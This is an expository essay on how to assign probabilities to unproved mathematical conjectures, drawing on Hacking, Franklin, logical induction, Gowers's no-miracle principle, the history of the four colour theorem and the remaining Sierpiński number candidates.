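The difficulty is that people keep thinking of new statements. Adding a fourth statement to the table would split some rows in two, and the rules don't determine how to divide the credence between the halves. They don't determine the starting credences either. Any five credences that add up to 1 would satisfy the rules, including ones that give the strong form 0.001. As Corfield notes, even the sensible credence of 1/10 for each possible value of an unknown digit of π doesn't follow from Hacking's rules. Someone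 could have a credence of 0.8 that the digit is 9 without breaking any of them.

### Evidence without omniscience

Corfield is more interested in how mathematicians reason than in finding a complete set of rules. In a comment on Yuan's post he gives an example of learning that standard probability theory can't represent. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, where h is the height and R and r are the radii of the two circular ends. The correct formula is

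**area = π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²)**

but the student is only 50% sure of having got it right. A friend points out that setting h to 0 gives π(R + r)(R − r), or π(R² − r²), which is the area of the flat ring between two circles. The student already knew the area of the ring, but hadn't noticed that the formula gave it. Suppose the student had put the chance that the formula was wrong but still passed this test at 0.1. The new credence is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

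On the standard theory, the probability doesn't change here, because the correct formula is a theorem, and so is the fact that it gives the right area for a ring. Corfield thinks that examples like this also help with the long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of science of how a theory can gain support from a fact that everyone already knew. People who already know the fact may still learn that the theory accounts for it.

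Many such judgements don't need exact figures. Before anyone had proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compasses is impossible, the French Academy of Sciences was refusing to read the many supposed solutions that unknown authors sent in. In Corfield's reconstruction of its reasoning, the probability that such a solution is correct is the probability that squaring the circle is possible, multiplied by the probability that, if it is possible, this unknown author has managed to do it. Both were very small, so their product was tiny, and the Academy could decide without estimating either precisely.

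In *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, the mathematician and philosopher James Franklin (2020) claims that a given body of evidence supports a given conclusion to a fixed degree, as a matter of logic, whether or not anyone can calculate it. On his view, a jury's verdict on the evidence is right or wrong in this sense, and so is a mathematician's assessment of a conjecture. Pólya, by contrast, left the size of any change in confidence to the individual mathematician.

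Franklin also addresses the problem that if the evidence logically implies the conjecture, its degree of support for the conjecture should be 1. He answers that two statements can be connected in more than one way. Before the Greeks developed geometry by proof, people could measure many triangles with equal sides, find that they all had equal angles, and expect the next one to have them too. Mathematicians later proved that equal sides imply equal angles. Franklin argues that the measurements had already been good evidence, and that finding a proof didn't change this.

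This account convincingly explains why the measurements counted, but it leaves a gap in the mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, P(conclusion | evidence) has one value, which is 1 when the evidence implies the conclusion. To give the measurements a strength of, say, 0.9, Franklin needs a quantity that depends on which connections people have found so far. Such a quantity is close to what Hacking proposed, and it depends partly on the reasoner.

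When researchers do calculate a figure, it depends on how they describe the alternative. Franklin reports an analysis by Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers of whether all ten digits occur equally often in π. They found that the first 100 million digits were 1.86 × 10^30 times more probable if the digits were equally common than under the alternative they chose. To get this ratio, they had to say how probable different unequal frequencies would be if the hypothesis were false. For most conjectures, nobody has an agreed description of what would be true if the conjecture were false. Shalizi calls this problem "crippling", and it is the same difficulty as finding s in the updating formula.

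### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed bound, they were tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture, and they ask how much to raise it. They object that Hacking's approach only postpones this kind of question, because it relaxes the rules until someone proves a connection between two statements but doesn't explain what credences to have before then.

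Logical induction is a proposed standard for judging a whole history of credences rather than the credences someone has on one day. It uses an imagined market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. Prices change daily while a separate program slowly produces theorems. The traders are also programs, and the time each takes to compute its daily trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

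Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. These labellings are like the rows of the table above. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. This is a milder version of the requirement that nobody should accept bets that are certain to lose, because it protects only against traders who can compute their bets quickly. The standard rules protect against every possible bookmaker, including one who knows all the theorems.

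Suppose that on day n the market always charges 20 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader can keep its possible loss small by selling one share, waiting for the theorem program to reach that digit, and then selling another. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average, so it is about $100 ahead after a thousand sales. Its profit would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could profit in the same way by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient program can predict the digits any better. This supplies the 1/10 missing from Hacking's rules.

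Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. Oscar Cunningham outlined the method in the comments on Yuan's post. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, giving each a weight. Traders must adjust their bets smoothly as prices change, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price passes 60 cents. A theorem about continuous functions therefore guarantees that there are always prices at which the combined trader has no profitable bet. The algorithm finds and uses those prices.

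In the limit of unlimited time, the credences obey the standard rules. If the axioms prove Goldbach's conjecture, its price approaches $1, and if they refute it, the price approaches $0. If they do neither, the price approaches a value strictly between the two, even though the conjecture would then be true. So Shalizi's cases apply in the limit, but at any earlier time a theorem's price can lie between $0 and $1 and change as the market processes more proofs.

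None of this determines a credence in Goldbach's conjecture today. Suppose that its proof will appear on day one million, and that until then the market charges only 1 cent a share. A trader that buys one share a day makes 99 cents on each, or just under $1 million in total. The criterion allows this because the profit is limited. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion is compatible with every credence from 0 to 1 on any particular date.

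The digits of π suit this method because they provide an endless series of similar questions, so traders can profit from a persistent mistake. Individual cases of Goldbach's conjecture form such a series too. If the conjecture is true, the price on day n of "the nth even number is the sum of two primes" approaches $1 as n grows. But the conjecture itself is a single statement, and high prices for its individual cases don't guarantee a high price for it.

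The number the algorithm produced each day would depend on the weights given to the traders and the order in which theorems arrived, and nobody has shown that it would be any good within a human lifetime. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Corfield complained in the comments that it can't concentrate on a chosen statement, as a mathematician assessing a conjecture does. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that if mathematicians have some efficient way of making good guesses, then one of the traders uses it too, so the prices must eventually be at least as accurate. His reply gives a reason to respect good guesses, but mathematicians still have to make them.

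*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) also uses the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved statements. MacFie concludes that some subjectivity would remain, including in proposals to let mathematicians publish results as very probably true without a full proof.

### Reasons instead of truth

Gowers tries to explain what the guesses are about, starting with a fixed number for which a probability clearly makes sense. He took five digits from the middle of 2^1200 and added them to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before checking he gave the result a 7% chance of being prime. The result, 1,006,441, is prime. The 7% was still reasonable, because about 7% of the numbers people might pick in similarly arbitrary ways are prime. It would have been unreasonable if he had used the last five digits of 2^1200,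 since the result would have been even.

Goldbach's conjecture is harder to see as one of many similar cases. Gowers suggests that when mathematicians call a conjecture probably true, they are judging whether a certain kind of reason exists. He connects reasons to truth through what he calls the no-miracle principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like a miracle has a reason. Large even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in a great many ways, so one that couldn't be written that way would look like a miracle. Mathematicians have studied the primes for centuries without finding any hint of a reason for such an exception, so they conclude that there is probably no reason and therefore no exception.

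In this argument, Goldbach's conjecture would need a reason to fail but might be true without one. Gowers credits the mathematician Don Zagier with the idea that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them means proving that what everyone would expect to happen does happen. This explains how someone can be almost certain of a conjecture while doubting that anyone will prove it soon, and why Gowers can be confident of Goldbach's conjecture even if the axioms don't decide it.

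Gowers applies the principle to P versus NP too. Anyone can quickly check whether two given primes multiply to 35,873,023. If P equalled NP, the fact that checking is easy would guarantee a fast way of finding the primes, for this and for much larger numbers. He thinks this would be miraculous because being able to multiply seems to have almost nothing to do with being able to factorize.

The word "probably" still needs explaining, since a reason either exists or doesn't. Gowers takes it to mean that only a small share of apparent miracles of the same kind turn out to have explanations. This makes it an ordinary probability, based on frequency, as long as people can identify which apparent miracles are of the same kind.

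### Where the argument needs naturalness

To look like a miracle, an outcome must have a simple description as well as being improbable. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. If the digits were random, that string would be exactly as improbable as 000000, but only 000000 would look like a miracle. So anyone applying the no-miracle principle must first judge which descriptions are simple or natural.

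They also have to decide which miracles are of the same kind. A person who knows little number theory would treat e^(π√163) as one of many arbitrary expressions and would be right to bet heavily against its being within a trillionth of a whole number, even though it is that close, and for a good reason. Someone who knows that 163 has a special role in number theory would group the expression differently and bet more cautiously. Motl's Sudetenland example has the same difficulty.

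Naturalness also matters for evidence. Gowers invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture: no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. Every case checked so far fits the rival just as well. He rejects it because it could be false without a miracle. If the primes behave as expected, 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes in many ways. The rival also contains a huge constant unrelated to the rest of the statement, and Gowers suggests that statements are more natural the less they rely on such constants.

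More knowledge can change which answer seems natural. Suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside it. With one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31, although doubling seems the obvious pattern and would give 32. The lines cross inside the circle at most once for every group of four points, so the number of regions can't grow faster than the fourth power of the number of points, as doubling eventually would. The simplest formula that fits the first five values and stays within this limit gives 31.

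Gowers uses this example to calculate a credence. From experience with similar problems, he puts the chance of a neat formula at 75%. If there isn't one, he thinks the count for six points could be any of about six numbers, so it would be 31 by luck about a sixth of the time. After he sees that it is 31, his credence in a neat formula becomes

**0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 1/6) = 18/19**

or about 0.95. Both inputs are judgements based on experience, and so is the decision to call this formula neat.

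Gowers doesn't claim to have a watertight definition of a miracle or a nice formula, and he doesn't try to justify the no-miracle principle. The principle works well in practice, but he finds it mysterious that mathematics contains so many patterns that turn out to have explanations.

### Putting a number on Goldbach's conjecture

Someone who accepts Gowers's account could reach a number by splitting the ways in which Goldbach's conjecture might be false:

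**P(false) = P(false for a reason) + P(false for no reason)**

Suppose someone thinks that about 1 in 100 miracles of this kind have an explanation, and allows a further 1 in 1,000 chance that the no-miracle principle fails here. Their credence in the conjecture is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.001, or 0.989. If they put the share of explained miracles at 1 in 10 and kept the same allowance, they would get 0.899. Gowers says what to estimate, but they have to decide which miracles count as similar and guess what share have an explanation. He gives no figure for Goldbach's conjecture. For the Riemann hypothesis, he suggested at least 90%, speaking "very much as a non-expert".

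Hacking's and Gaifman's rules can't produce the 0.989, but they can reveal mistakes in how someone uses it, such as giving the weak form a probability of only 0.95 before Helfgott proved it.

On Franklin's view, 0.989 could be objectively too high or too low for the evidence, but he gives no way to calculate the right figure for Goldbach's conjecture and doesn't think a precise one is needed. Corfield's cone example shows how to revise a credence after noticing a new connection, provided the person can estimate how often a wrong formula would pass the same test.

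Logical induction doesn't rule out 0.989 either, since it allows any number on a given day. But it suggests a way to test the method behind the number. If someone uses the same method on a long series of conjectures, and a tenth of those priced at 99 cents keep turning out false, a trader could make money by betting against those conjectures.

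## Does it help to know what a counterexample must look like?

The four colour theorem was a conjecture for 124 years, and for most of that time mathematicians knew quite a lot about what a counterexample would look like. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Neighbours must share a stretch of border, and each country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852 after colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but it contained a mistake that nobody pointed out until 1890. The two readers in the 2011 exchange disagreed about whether the sound parts of that proof gave anyone a reason to believe the theorem.

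### From maps to graphs

Kempe's argument is easier to follow if we draw each country as a point, called a vertex, and join each pair of neighbours with a line, called an edge. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas pictures the vertices as capital cities. Roads between the capitals of neighbouring countries can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing, and a graph that can be drawn this way is called planar.

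Leonhard Euler found that a connected planar graph with V vertices, E edges and F regions (counting the outside as a region) always satisfies

**V − E + F = 2**

Suppose the graph has at least three vertices. Every region then has at least three edges around it, and every edge has two sides, so 3F is at most 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula shows that E is at most 3V − 6. Each edge gives one neighbour to each of its two ends, so the total number of neighbours, added up over all the vertices, is 2E, which is at most 6V − 12. If every vertex had six or more neighbours, this total would be at least 6V, so some vertex must have at most five.

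### Kempe's argument

Suppose the conjecture is false. Then some maps need more than four colours, and at least one of these has the fewest countries. If any country is removed from this minimal counterexample, four colours are enough for the rest. Some country has at most five neighbours, so Kempe could always choose to remove one of those. He tried to show that he could always put it back and find a colour for it, perhaps after recolouring some of the other countries. The minimal counterexample would then need only four colours, so it couldn't exist.

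If the missing country has three or fewer neighbours, they use at most three colours and the fourth is free.

Four neighbours may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. Mathematicians now use the term Kempe chain for the set of countries one can reach from the red neighbour by stepping only between red and blue countries. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because any red or blue country that borders the chain already belongs to it. If the chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour blue, and the missing country can be red. If it does, the chain and the missing country together contain a closed ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. No green–yellow chain can cross the ring, so swapping green and yellow in the green neighbour's chain turns that neighbour yellow without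 changing the yellow one, and the missing country can be green.

With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Suppose the neighbours are blue, red, green, yellow and red in clockwise order. The two red ones can't be next to each other, because every region of a minimal counterexample's graph is a triangle. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) gives a short proof of this. If a region had four or more corners, two of them wouldn't be neighbours. Merging those two would give a smaller graph, which could be coloured with four colours, and separating them again would give a four-colouring of the original.

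If no blue–green chain links the blue and green neighbours, swapping those colours along the chain from the blue neighbour frees blue for the missing country. The same method works if no blue–yellow chain links the blue and yellow neighbours. The difficult case is when both chains exist. The blue–green chain separates the first red neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe swapped red and yellow starting from that red neighbour, turning it yellow. The blue–yellow chain separates the second red neighbour from the green one, so he swapped red and green starting from that neighbour, turning it green. No neighbour would then be red, so the missing country could be coloured red.

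Each swap is valid alone, but the two can interfere because the blue–green and blue–yellow chains can cross at a blue country. The first swap may then turn a yellow country red while the second turns a green country next to it red. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. *The four colour theorem*, an article in MacTutor's online history of mathematics, reports that Kempe himself told the London Mathematical Society about the error and said he couldn't correct it. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin, apparently unaware of Heawood's paper, found the same flaw using a map with 15 countries. Both maps can be coloured another way with four colours, so they refute Kempe's argument but not the conjecture.

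### What survived

The argument does prove that five colours are enough. The only difficult case is a country whose five neighbours have five different colours, say 1 to 5 in clockwise order. If the 1–3 chain from the first neighbour doesn't reach the third, swapping the colours along it frees colour 1. If it does, it separates the second neighbour from the fourth, so swapping colours 2 and 4 along the chain from the second neighbour frees colour 2. Each case needs only one swap, so no other swap can interfere with it. Thomas credits Kempe with this five colour theorem, while Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, credits Heawood with salvaging it from Kempe's argument.

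Kempe's treatment of countries with four or fewer neighbours was also correct, so every country in a minimal counterexample has at least five. If each country gets a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours, Euler's formula implies that the scores add up to 12 when every region of the graph is a triangle. In a minimal counterexample, only countries with exactly five neighbours have a positive score, and theirs is 1, so there must be at least twelve of them.

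Infinitely many maps fit this description, including the pattern of 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons on a traditional football. That pattern can be coloured with one colour for the pentagons and three for the hexagons, so it isn't a counterexample.

### How much the surviving results were worth

George Pólya's rule is that proving a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible, especially if the consequence had seemed doubtful. If C is the conjecture and R is something it implies, then

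**P(C | R) = P(C) / P(R)**

where P(R) is the credence in R before anyone proves it. This is the division that connected the strong and weak forms of Goldbach's conjecture.

The four colour conjecture implies the five colour theorem. Suppose that in 1878 someone had a credence of 0.6 that four colours are always enough, 0.2 that some maps need five but none need more, and 0.2 that some maps need six or more. Their credence in the five colour theorem was then 0.8, so a proof of it should raise their credence in the conjecture to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. But anyone who knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours could quickly work out that six colours are enough, since one of the six is always free for that country. If they also thought it very unlikely that any map needs all six, and put the five colour theorem at 0.98, the proof would raise 0.6 only to 0.61.

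The other surviving result, that every country in a minimal counterexample has at least five neighbours, also follows from the conjecture, because if the conjecture is true, no minimal counterexample exists. Let s be the chance that, if the conjecture is false, some minimal counterexample has a country with four or fewer neighbours, so that the result fails. Then P(R) is p + (1 − p)(1 − s), and Pólya's rule becomes the updating formula for searches.

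Showing that a minimal counterexample to the four-colour conjecture has no country with three or fewer neighbours should not change anyone's confidence in the conjecture, because that step would have succeeded even if the conjecture were false. Three colours, for example, are not enough for every map, since Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another and need four. Yet the same reasoning shows that a minimal counterexample to the three-colour claim has no country with two or fewer neighbours.

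The step for four neighbours is a better test. On the surface of a doughnut, seven countries can all border one another, so four colours aren't enough. The smallest map that needs a fifth colour there has five countries, each bordering the other four. Kempe's swap doesn't work on this map because a closed ring on a doughnut needn't separate one side from the other. Someone might reasonably have expected the conjecture to fail in the same way on flat maps, if it failed at all, but Kempe proved that it doesn't.

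But five such countries were an obvious way for the conjecture to fail, and some people had already ruled them out. By 1860 Augustus De Morgan, who had taught Guthrie, was sure that if four countries all border one another, the others enclose one of them, so a fifth country can't border it. He thought this had to be assumed without proof, but the inequality above proves that five countries can't all border one another. They would need 10 edges, and a planar graph with five vertices has at most 3 × 5 − 6 = 9. For De Morgan, Kempe's step excluded only less obvious counterexamples, so s should have been smaller for him than for someone who had never considered the question.

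| s | Credence in R before the proof | Credence in the conjecture, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

Anyone who studies Kempe's paper with Heawood's correction also learns that a promising method failed. This can lower their confidence, because simple colour swaps could have proved the conjecture only if it was true. Suppose someone thought that swaps had a 30% chance of working if the conjecture was true. Learning that they don't work multiplies the odds in favour of the conjecture by 0.7. If s is 0.3, learning the surviving result multiplies the odds by 1/0.7, so the two effects cancel and a credence of 0.5 doesn't change.

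The more permissive reader in the 2011 exchange was therefore right that a flawed proof can be evidence, but went too far in claiming that anyone who knows Kempe's argument should be more confident than someone who doesn't. A person who had high hopes for the method may end up less confident than before once it fails. The failure doesn't lower the confidence of someone who never expected such a short proof to succeed, and they still gain whatever support the surviving results provide.

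The stricter reader suggested treating the gap in a proof as an extra premise. If that premise was merely doubtful, the argument could still give the conclusion some support. Kempe's missing premise is that no minimal counterexample contains a country with five neighbours. He had already shown that every minimal counterexample would contain one, so the premise is true exactly when the conjecture is, and it can't provide independent support for the conjecture.

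### Does only the failure to find a counterexample count?

The surviving results are theorems, and Pólya's rule applies to them whether or not anyone goes on to look for a counterexample. They therefore count as evidence, although the stricter reader last replied that the only evidence was mathematicians' failure to find a counterexample, and that this lay outside mathematics. Only a logically omniscient reasoner would learn nothing from these theorems, and such a reasoner would have been certain of the four colour theorem from the start.

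Mathematicians' failure to find a counterexample was also weaker evidence than it sounds. Between 1879 and 1890, people who accepted Kempe's proof had no reason to look for one. After that, mathematicians knew that every country in a minimal counterexample had at least five neighbours, but this still left infinitely many maps to check. They may have had little chance of finding a counterexample even if one existed.

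In the 1960s, Edward F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin made a more serious search. According to Wilson, he became remarkably good at constructing maps that avoided every pattern then known to be impossible in a minimal counterexample, and he hoped that one of them would need five colours. His failure to find one should count for more than failures on thousands of random maps, because any minimal counterexample would also have to avoid those patterns.

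This evidence is partly mathematical. A four-colouring of one of Moore's maps proves that the map isn't a counterexample, and anyone can check it. But estimating s also requires judging how good Moore was at choosing maps. A computer search likewise requires an estimate of how likely it was to find a counterexample. That estimate may not be mathematical, but it still matters when deciding how confident to be.

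### Tait's stronger conjecture

Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, published another failed proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in it in 1891. But Tait did show that the conjecture can be restated in terms of colouring borders instead of countries. Mathematicians need only consider maps where exactly three countries meet at every corner. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that if every border on such a map separates two different countries, the borders can be coloured with three colours so that all three appear at every corner.

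Thomas converts a colouring of countries into a colouring of borders by labelling the four colours 00, 10, 01 and 11 and giving each border the sum of the labels on either side, adding the digits separately and counting 1 + 1 as 0. Neighbouring countries have different labels, so no border gets 00, and the borders need only the other three labels. Because the two colouring problems are equivalent, any evidence about colouring borders is also evidence about colouring countries, though the equivalence doesn't by itself make the conjecture more likely.

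Tait also made a stronger conjecture about solids with flat faces, no dents and three faces meeting at every corner, such as a cube. He thought one could always trace a closed loop along the edges of such a solid, visiting every corner exactly once. This would have implied the four colour theorem. The loop divides the faces into two groups, one on each side. Each remaining edge joins two corners of the loop and cuts its side in two. Changing colour at every such edge therefore colours one group with two colours, and the other group can use the other two.

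William Tutte refuted Tait's conjecture in 1946 with a solid that has 46 corners and 25 faces. Four colours are still enough for that solid, but one possible reason for believing the four colour conjecture had gone. If T is Tait's conjecture, which implies C, then

**P(C | T is false) = (P(C) − P(T)) / (1 − P(T))**

Someone who gave the four colour conjecture a probability of 0.8 and Tait's conjecture 0.5 should have lowered the first to (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 when Tait's was refuted. If they had given Tait's only 0.1, the 0.8 should have dropped to about 0.78. Refuting a statement that would have implied a conjecture can only lower confidence in the conjecture, which is the counterpart of Pólya's rule that proving a consequence of it can only raise confidence.

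The refutation also showed that checking small maps can be misleading. The smallest counterexamples to Tait's conjecture have 38 corners and 21 faces, so this natural and closely related statement about maps holds for every map with up to 20 countries but fails for some with 21.

### Narrowing down the minimal counterexample

After Heawood, mathematicians kept Kempe's plan but looked for larger patterns. A configuration is a group of neighbouring countries, together with how many neighbours each has. It is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, after Kempe swaps if necessary. No minimal counterexample can contain a reducible configuration. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations would therefore prove the theorem.

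Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of single countries with up to five neighbours, and his argument failed only for the country with five. Almost all the difficulty was in that one case. Wolfgang Haken, who later helped prove the four colour theorem, reduced the Poincaré conjecture in topology to 200 cases and settled 198, but he couldn't settle the last two. Counting settled cases is therefore a poor way to decide how confident to be, because the remaining cases tend to be the hardest and may include a counterexample.

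In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced Kempe's troublesome case with two larger ones. He showed that if every country has at least five neighbours, some country with exactly five borders another with five or six. Wilson proves this by treating the scores used above as electric charges that add up to 12. Suppose that countries with five neighbours border only countries with seven or more. Each country with five neighbours starts with a charge of 1 and can give a fifth of it to each neighbour, ending with 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it would become positive only if at least six of its neighbours had exactly five neighbours. Two of those six would border each other, which the assumption forbids. Countries with more than seven neighbours start too low to become positive. So no country ends with a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

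George Birkhoff made the other half of the plan systematic in 1913. One of his reducible configurations is a diamond of four countries, each with five neighbours, inside a ring of six others. There are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and Kempe swaps turn each of the other fifteen into one that does. Birkhoff also proved that a minimal counterexample has no ring of four or fewer countries with others both inside and outside it, and that a ring of five must have a single country on one side.

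By combining such results with counting arguments, mathematicians proved that any counterexample had to be larger and larger. MacTutor gives these dates and sizes.

| Year | Proved by | Four colours are enough for every map with up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Philip Franklin | 25 countries |
| 1926 | Reynolds | 27 countries |
| 1940 | Winn | 35 countries |
| 1970 | Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple | 39 countries |
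| 1976 | Jean Mayer | 95 countries |

Wilson dates Ore and Stemple's result to 1968 and gives 40 countries instead of 39, but progress was slow for half a century on either account. How much these limits should have raised anyone's confidence depends on how large they expected the smallest counterexample to be. Tait's conjecture fails for a map with 21 countries, which makes the limit of 95 somewhat reassuring, but one related conjecture is little evidence for estimating that size.

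Most of the doubts Wilson records from the years before the proof were about the method. In 1974 Tutte wrote that people who hoped to succeed with unavoidable sets were real optimists, because the approach seemed unlikely to work. He could think this and still be confident that four colours were enough. Moore came closer to doubting the conjecture itself, since he hoped to find a map that needed five colours, but he may not have expected to find one.

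### The proof and its successors

By 1970 Heinrich Heesch had reduced the problem to about 8,900 configurations, some too large for any computer of the time. A configuration's difficulty depends mainly on the size of the ring around it. The number of essentially different colourings rises from 31 for a ring of 6 to 199,291 for a ring of 14.

In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration, known as the horseshoe, was reducible. Heesch had already listed it as reducible, and rumours of a proof spread. A 26-hour computer run then showed that it was not reducible. People who had become almost certain of the theorem because of the horseshoe should have gone back to roughly their earlier confidence, since the whole argument depended on that configuration.

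Haken and Kenneth Appel looked for an unavoidable set of configurations that were likely to be reducible. When the computer took too long to prove one reducible, they could usually find replacements easily. By late 1974 they had proved that a set free of two known obstacles to reducibility existed and that they could construct it. Someone following the work could reasonably have become very confident before it was finished, because one bad configuration would no longer stop the proof.

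Appel and Haken finished their proof of the four-color theorem in June 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time. Their first version had 1,936 reducible configurations and the published one had 1,482, which they later cut to 1,405. To prove the set unavoidable, they used 487 rules for moving charge between countries and checked about 10,000 cases by hand.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas tried to verify this proof, gave up after a week and wrote their own. Their proof, published in 1997, has 633 configurations and 32 rules, and uses a computer for both halves of the argument. In 2004 Georges Gonthier turned their approach into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines, which the proof-checking program Coq verified.

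Kempe's most valuable contribution turned out to be his method of swapping colours. Every later correct proof has used it, as Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. In 1890 the swaps were a reason to hope for a proof but not to think the conjecture true, because they would have helped mathematicians describe its minimal counterexamples equally well if it had been false.

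The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's proof made the theorem look like a "monstrous coincidence", because it gave no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. The new proof by Inoue and colleagues makes the theorem look less like a coincidence. Earlier proofs found at least one reducible configuration, or one of the rings that Birkhoff had excluded, in every graph whose regions are all triangles. The new proof uses a list of 8,202 configurations to find many that don't touch one another, and their number grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A large map therefore has many features that rule it out as a minimal counterexample. The proof still relies on a computer. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, still hopes for one that doesn't.

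## Does a small set of possible counterexamples make a conjecture likely?

Kempe's surviving results left fewer places for a counterexample to the four colour theorem. People who think a counterexample is less likely when it has less room mean different things when they call that room small. They may mean that only a few candidates are left to check, that infinitely many exceptions are possible but must be very rare, or that an exception would have to meet so many conditions at once that nobody can picture one.

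None of these is a probability. For example, the claim that every prime number is odd could fail only at an even prime. Every even number is divisible by 2, so the only candidate among infinitely many primes is 2 itself. The room for an exception is small in every sense, but the claim is false because 2 is prime.

### Five numbers left

In 1960 Wacław Sierpiński proved that for infinitely many odd numbers k, k × 2^n + 1 is not prime for any positive whole number n. Mathematicians call such a k a Sierpiński number. For most odd k, a small n gives a prime, which rules k out. For k = 7, n = 1 gives 15, which isn't prime, but n = 2 gives 29, which is. Others take longer, and k = 47 gives no prime until n = 583.

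Testing exponents one at a time can never show that k is a Sierpiński number, because there are always more exponents. The usual proof uses a covering set, a finite set of primes at least one of which divides k × 2^n + 1 for every n. John Selfridge found one for 78557 in 1962, according to *sierpinski number bust* (2014), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog. It consists of 3, 5, 7, 13, 19, 37 and 73, which divide 78557 × 2^n + 1 for the following exponents.

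| Exponent n | Prime that divides 78557 × 2^n + 1 |
|---|---|
| even | 3 |
| 1 more than a multiple of 4 | 5 |
| 7 more than a multiple of 12 | 7 |
| 11 more than a multiple of 12 | 13 |
| 3 more than a multiple of 36 | 73 |
| 15 more than a multiple of 36 | 19 |
| 27 more than a multiple of 36 | 37 |

Every positive whole number n fits one of these rows, so 78557 × 2^n + 1 always has a small prime factor and is never prime.

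The conjecture is that 78557 is the smallest Sierpiński number. There are 39,278 smaller odd numbers, and a single prime of the form k·2^n + 1, with n a positive integer, is enough to rule out a given number k. Such primes have been found for all but five: 21181, 22699, 24737, 55459 and 67607.

In 2002, when volunteers started a shared computing project called Seventeen or Bust, 17 candidates were left. Some took a long time to eliminate. According to PlanetMath's *eliminated Sierpiński number candidates*, 4847 first gave a prime at exponent 3,321,063. The most recent prime listed in *Seventeen or Bust*, the project's entry in a database of large primes, is 10223 × 2^31172165 + 1, which dates from 2016 and has more than nine million digits. PrimeGrid, the volunteer network that took over the search, was still running it in 2026. *Multi Reservation:16*, a November 2024 entry on a wiki for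 prime hunters, gives 42,252,000 as the highest exponent in the range.

A finite search could therefore prove this conjecture but never refute it, the reverse of the situation with Goldbach's conjecture. A counterexample would never produce a prime, so someone would have to find a covering set or some other proof to show that it was one.

If the conjecture is false, the counterexample must be among the five numbers that remain out of 39,278, because clearing the easy numbers couldn't have removed a real one. The share that remains, about 0.013%, is therefore not the chance that the conjecture is false.

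### What an empty search is worth here

How strongly the lack of a prime so far suggests that any of the five is a counterexample depends on how often a candidate that does eventually produce a prime would go this long without one. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. The logarithm of k × 2^n + 1 grows in proportion to n, so the chance that it is prime falls roughly like c/n, where c depends on k. If small primes divide most of the numbers in the sequence, c is small, and candidates with a small c tend to go longest without a prime.

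Adding up c/n from exponent A to exponent B gives about c × ln(B/A) expected primes. For a candidate with no covering set, the chance of seeing none is then about

**(A/B)^c**

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.3 and that a search runs from exponent 1 million to 40 million. The chance of finding no prime is (1/40)^0.3, or about 0.33. A real exception gives no prime with probability 1. Someone who began with a 1% suspicion that the candidate was a real exception should therefore end with

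**0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.33) ≈ 0.03**

The search has found no primes for the remaining candidates, which has tripled the odds of a real exception, though those odds are still small. Each failure counts only slightly against the conjecture. Near exponent 40 million, one more failure raises the odds by less than one part in 100 million. Finding a prime for a candidate proves that it is not an exception.

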